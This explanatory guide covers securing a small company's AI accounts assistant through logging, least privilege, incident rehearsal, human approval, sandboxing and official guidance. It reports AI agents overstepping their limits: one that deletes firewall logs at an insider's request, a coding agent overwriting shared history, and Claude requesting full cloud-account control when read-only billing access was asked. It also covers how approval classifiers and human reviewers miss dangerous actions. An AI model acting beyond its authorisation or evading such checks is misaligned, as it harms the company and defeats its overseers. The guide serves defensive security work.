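If the accounts assistant is allowed to pay suppliers, a log that shows only that it made a payment is of little use. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The company should also record the clerk's request, the documents in the model's input and the name of anyone who approved the action. An investigator who finds a hostile invoice can then list every payment and message that followed it.

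The assistant must not be able to edit these logs. The Australian Signals Directorate guide describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. The guide recommends isolating agents from the logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

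They also warn that logs of agents' work can become so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. A small company will get more from a few alerts than from storing full logs that nobody reads. Good candidates for alerts are refused calls, the first use of a privilege, a new recipient and any approval given within a second or two.

### Removing unused privileges

Every three months, the owner can compare the assistant's privileges with the log and remove those it hasn't used. Disabling a privilege for a month before deleting it is safer, because a mistake then causes one failed task instead of a day of rebuilding. An administrator can grant rarely needed privileges, such as an export for the annual audit, for only the few days they are needed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend temporary credentials of this kind for high-impact actions.

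The log doesn't show every excess privilege. For example, an assistant may use its access to the whole ledger every day, but only to look up single invoices. The owner has to ask whether a narrower operation would be enough.

When the company retires a connection, someone has to revoke its token at the service that issued it, because removing the plug-in from the assistant leaves the token valid. The company also has to delete the upload link, stored memories and search index entries. ETSI requires an operator that decommissions a system to securely delete the applicable data and configuration details.

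### Rehearsing the cut-off

ETSI also requires a tested plan for handling incidents and another for recovery. For the upload folder, the steps could be:

1. Close the upload link.
2. Stop the assistant's running and queued jobs.
3. Revoke its ledger and email tokens.
4. Hold the payments it has scheduled but the bank hasn't sent.
5. Copy the logs and list everything the assistant did after the suspicious file arrived.
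6. Restore any changed records from a copy made before that.

A rehearsal will reveal problems that are hard to see on paper. The employee on duty may not have permission to revoke a token. The ledger may accept a revoked token for up to ten more minutes, so it needs its own switch to block the assistant. Clerks also need a practised way to pay invoices by hand, because without one a manager will hesitate to cut off the assistant at the end of the month, when a fraud might be most expensive.

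### Human approval as a limit on privileges

If only a clerk's login can change bank details, the assistant doesn't have that privilege, however often it proposes a change. But the safeguard then depends on the clerk's attention, which is less constant through the day than the restrictions on a narrow token.

The Australian Signals Directorate guide recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would be damaging, such as sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. The accounts assistant would need approval for new bank details, the first payment to a new supplier, payments above the limit and emails to an address that isn't on record. Searching and drafting don't need approval. A routine payment at the agreed price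 to an account on record doesn't need it either, because ordinary code has already checked everything a clerk would.

The approver must see the values the software will use. For new bank details, that means the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers in full, the document the new number came from, and the payments that would go to the new account. All of this has to fit on the screen, which it didn't in the WhatsApp demonstration. The model shouldn't write the explanation, because hostile text may have influenced the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution, in which the software removes the agent's own messages before auto mode's classifier reads the session, so that those messages can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

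An approval should also cover only the action it names. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which its coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. People can make the same mistake, so a clerk who approves a supplier's new account number shouldn't see a button that also approves the supplier's future changes.

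### Measured approval rates

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to the same article. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that anyone was careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some requests, though perhaps because a plan was poor rather than dangerous.

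A controlled study gives better evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

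Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including all but six of those the testers caught. Adding the tired testers' checks to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only to 943, and the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had no code or money of their own at stake, so a clerk who works with real suppliers may be more careful. Shell commands are also harder to judge than a payment. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and a false account number looks like any other. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it had just made auto mode the default. The share of false bank details that clerks catch will probably differ from 13.6%, but the decline over a session is a good reason to ask them rarely.

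Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where a person approved each action, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

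A company can measure its own approvers in the same way. Now and then, the software can show a clerk a fake request to change bank details, which the ledger will discard whatever the clerk decides. This tests the clerk as well as the technical measures that support human oversight. ETSI requires organisations to verify and maintain those measures when they rely on such oversight to control a risk.

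### What sandboxing changed

The most direct remedy for habituation is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Claude Code could work freely within set limits on files and network addresses, and asked only when it needed to go outside them. At that rate, a session with 100 prompts would have 16, well below the 50 after which the testers did worst. Anthropic doesn't report whether its staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

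Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Anthropic warns in its documentation that sandboxing shell commands still leaves file tools and MCP servers running directly on the user's machine unless the whole program is inside a container or virtual machine.

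The accounts assistant acts through plug-ins, so a sandbox for shell commands would hardly reduce its approval prompts, but narrow operations do. For example, a payment operation can run without approval if it accepts only an order number, but a clerk would have to approve each payment if it accepted any account and amount. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for fixed limits of this general kind, on files, networks and the environment where code runs, over relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

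### Why excess privileges persist

People loosen limits partly for convenience. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that allow a whole programming language, which are nearly as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

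Such rules outlast the task that prompted them. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Broad defaults can also lead to excessive access, as when MCP clients request every scope a server lists. Agents can also choose too broad a role when they set up access for someone else. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, but auto mode blocked the change.

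Unclear ownership then keeps the privilege in place. An administrator who removes it may break something and get a complaint the same day, while leaving it alone causes no problem until an attack. An owner with a review date at least has to decide whether to keep it.

Anthropic's figures come from its records of its own product. They cover developers' settings, not the service accounts of finance departments. They also count broad permissions without showing how many were unnecessary. An independent audit comparing the privileges companies grant with those their assistants use would be much better evidence.

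The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community that publishes security guidance, uses the category "excessive agency" for damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected or manipulated output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this category rose from sixth to third in the project's 2026 list, and that excessive permissions are among its main causes. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that a community vote made up 75% of the ranking and data on 7,714 incidents the other 25%. The rise therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about.

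### What the official texts ask for

Three official texts give specific advice on the work described above.

| | Six-agency guide | NSA information sheet | ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI agents | MCP | AI models and systems |
| Limit to low-risk tasks | Yes, and to non-sensitive ones | No, but prefers local servers for private data | No |
| Privileges | The minimum for the task | The minimum for each server process | Only those the system needs, after a risk assessment |
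| Register | Agents, their identities and roles | MCP agents and tools, with versions and patches | All assets and their connections |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Warns of servers that change without new approval | Should be possible, and must work if the organisation relies on it |

None of these documents binds an ordinary company by itself. The six-agency guide and the NSA sheet are advice. The ETSI text uses "shall" for many provisions, but a company has to meet them only if it claims to follow the standard or has agreed to in a contract. The Estonian standards body EVS lists no directive or regulation as the basis for the same text in its record, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Data protection law may impose separate duties on the same system.

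The guidance differs most clearly on risky tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work. But the NSA, one of those partners, offers recommendations for "high-stakes or production environments" in its own MCP sheet. The joint guide itself isn't entirely consistent, since it also describes controls for high-stakes actions and a gradual increase in agents' autonomy. The most sensible reading is that the restriction applies until better standards and tests exist. On that reading, the accounts assistant could match invoices and draft queries now, but people would make the payments.

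OWASP's lists are also voluntary. Its 2026 list for language model applications still ranks prompt injection first, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports, and a separate list covers agents. These rankings help a company decide which risks to examine, but they don't provide a procedure for approving a connection. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend its guidance towards enforcing limits while an agent runs.

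The US standards agency NIST has not yet published an overlay adapting its general catalogue of security controls to agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) put the volume on agents last in a series of five, all due to be final in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the only draft text listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* was January's outline for predictive AI. The project had just changed its name because an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

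### Do tight limits push staff towards unapproved tools?

A strict rule could leave a company worse off than a looser one that staff follow. A clerk with 80 invoices and an AI assistant that can't pay any of them may look for another tool. If the clerk pastes the invoices into a personal chatbot account, the company has no register entry for that tool, no log of its use and no limits on it.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether. Many sessions also start with checks bypassed, which suggests the same thing. But in both cases people loosened the controls on an approved tool, and none of Anthropic's figures measures how often staff switch to an unapproved one.

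The objection applies much more to frequent interruptions than to narrow credentials. A clerk who pays invoices will never notice that the assistant's token can't open the payroll, or that its code takes the account number from the ledger. The company can make most of its limits invisible like this and interrupt staff only for the few actions that merit it. It can also answer requests for new connections within days, and treat any unapproved tool it finds as a request from someone who needed it.

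The ledger can refuse any tool whose key isn't in the register, so an unapproved assistant can't make a payment with its own key. That doesn't stop a clerk from copying suppliers' bank details into a chatbot. To prevent that, the company depends on offering an approved assistant good enough for clerks to prefer it.
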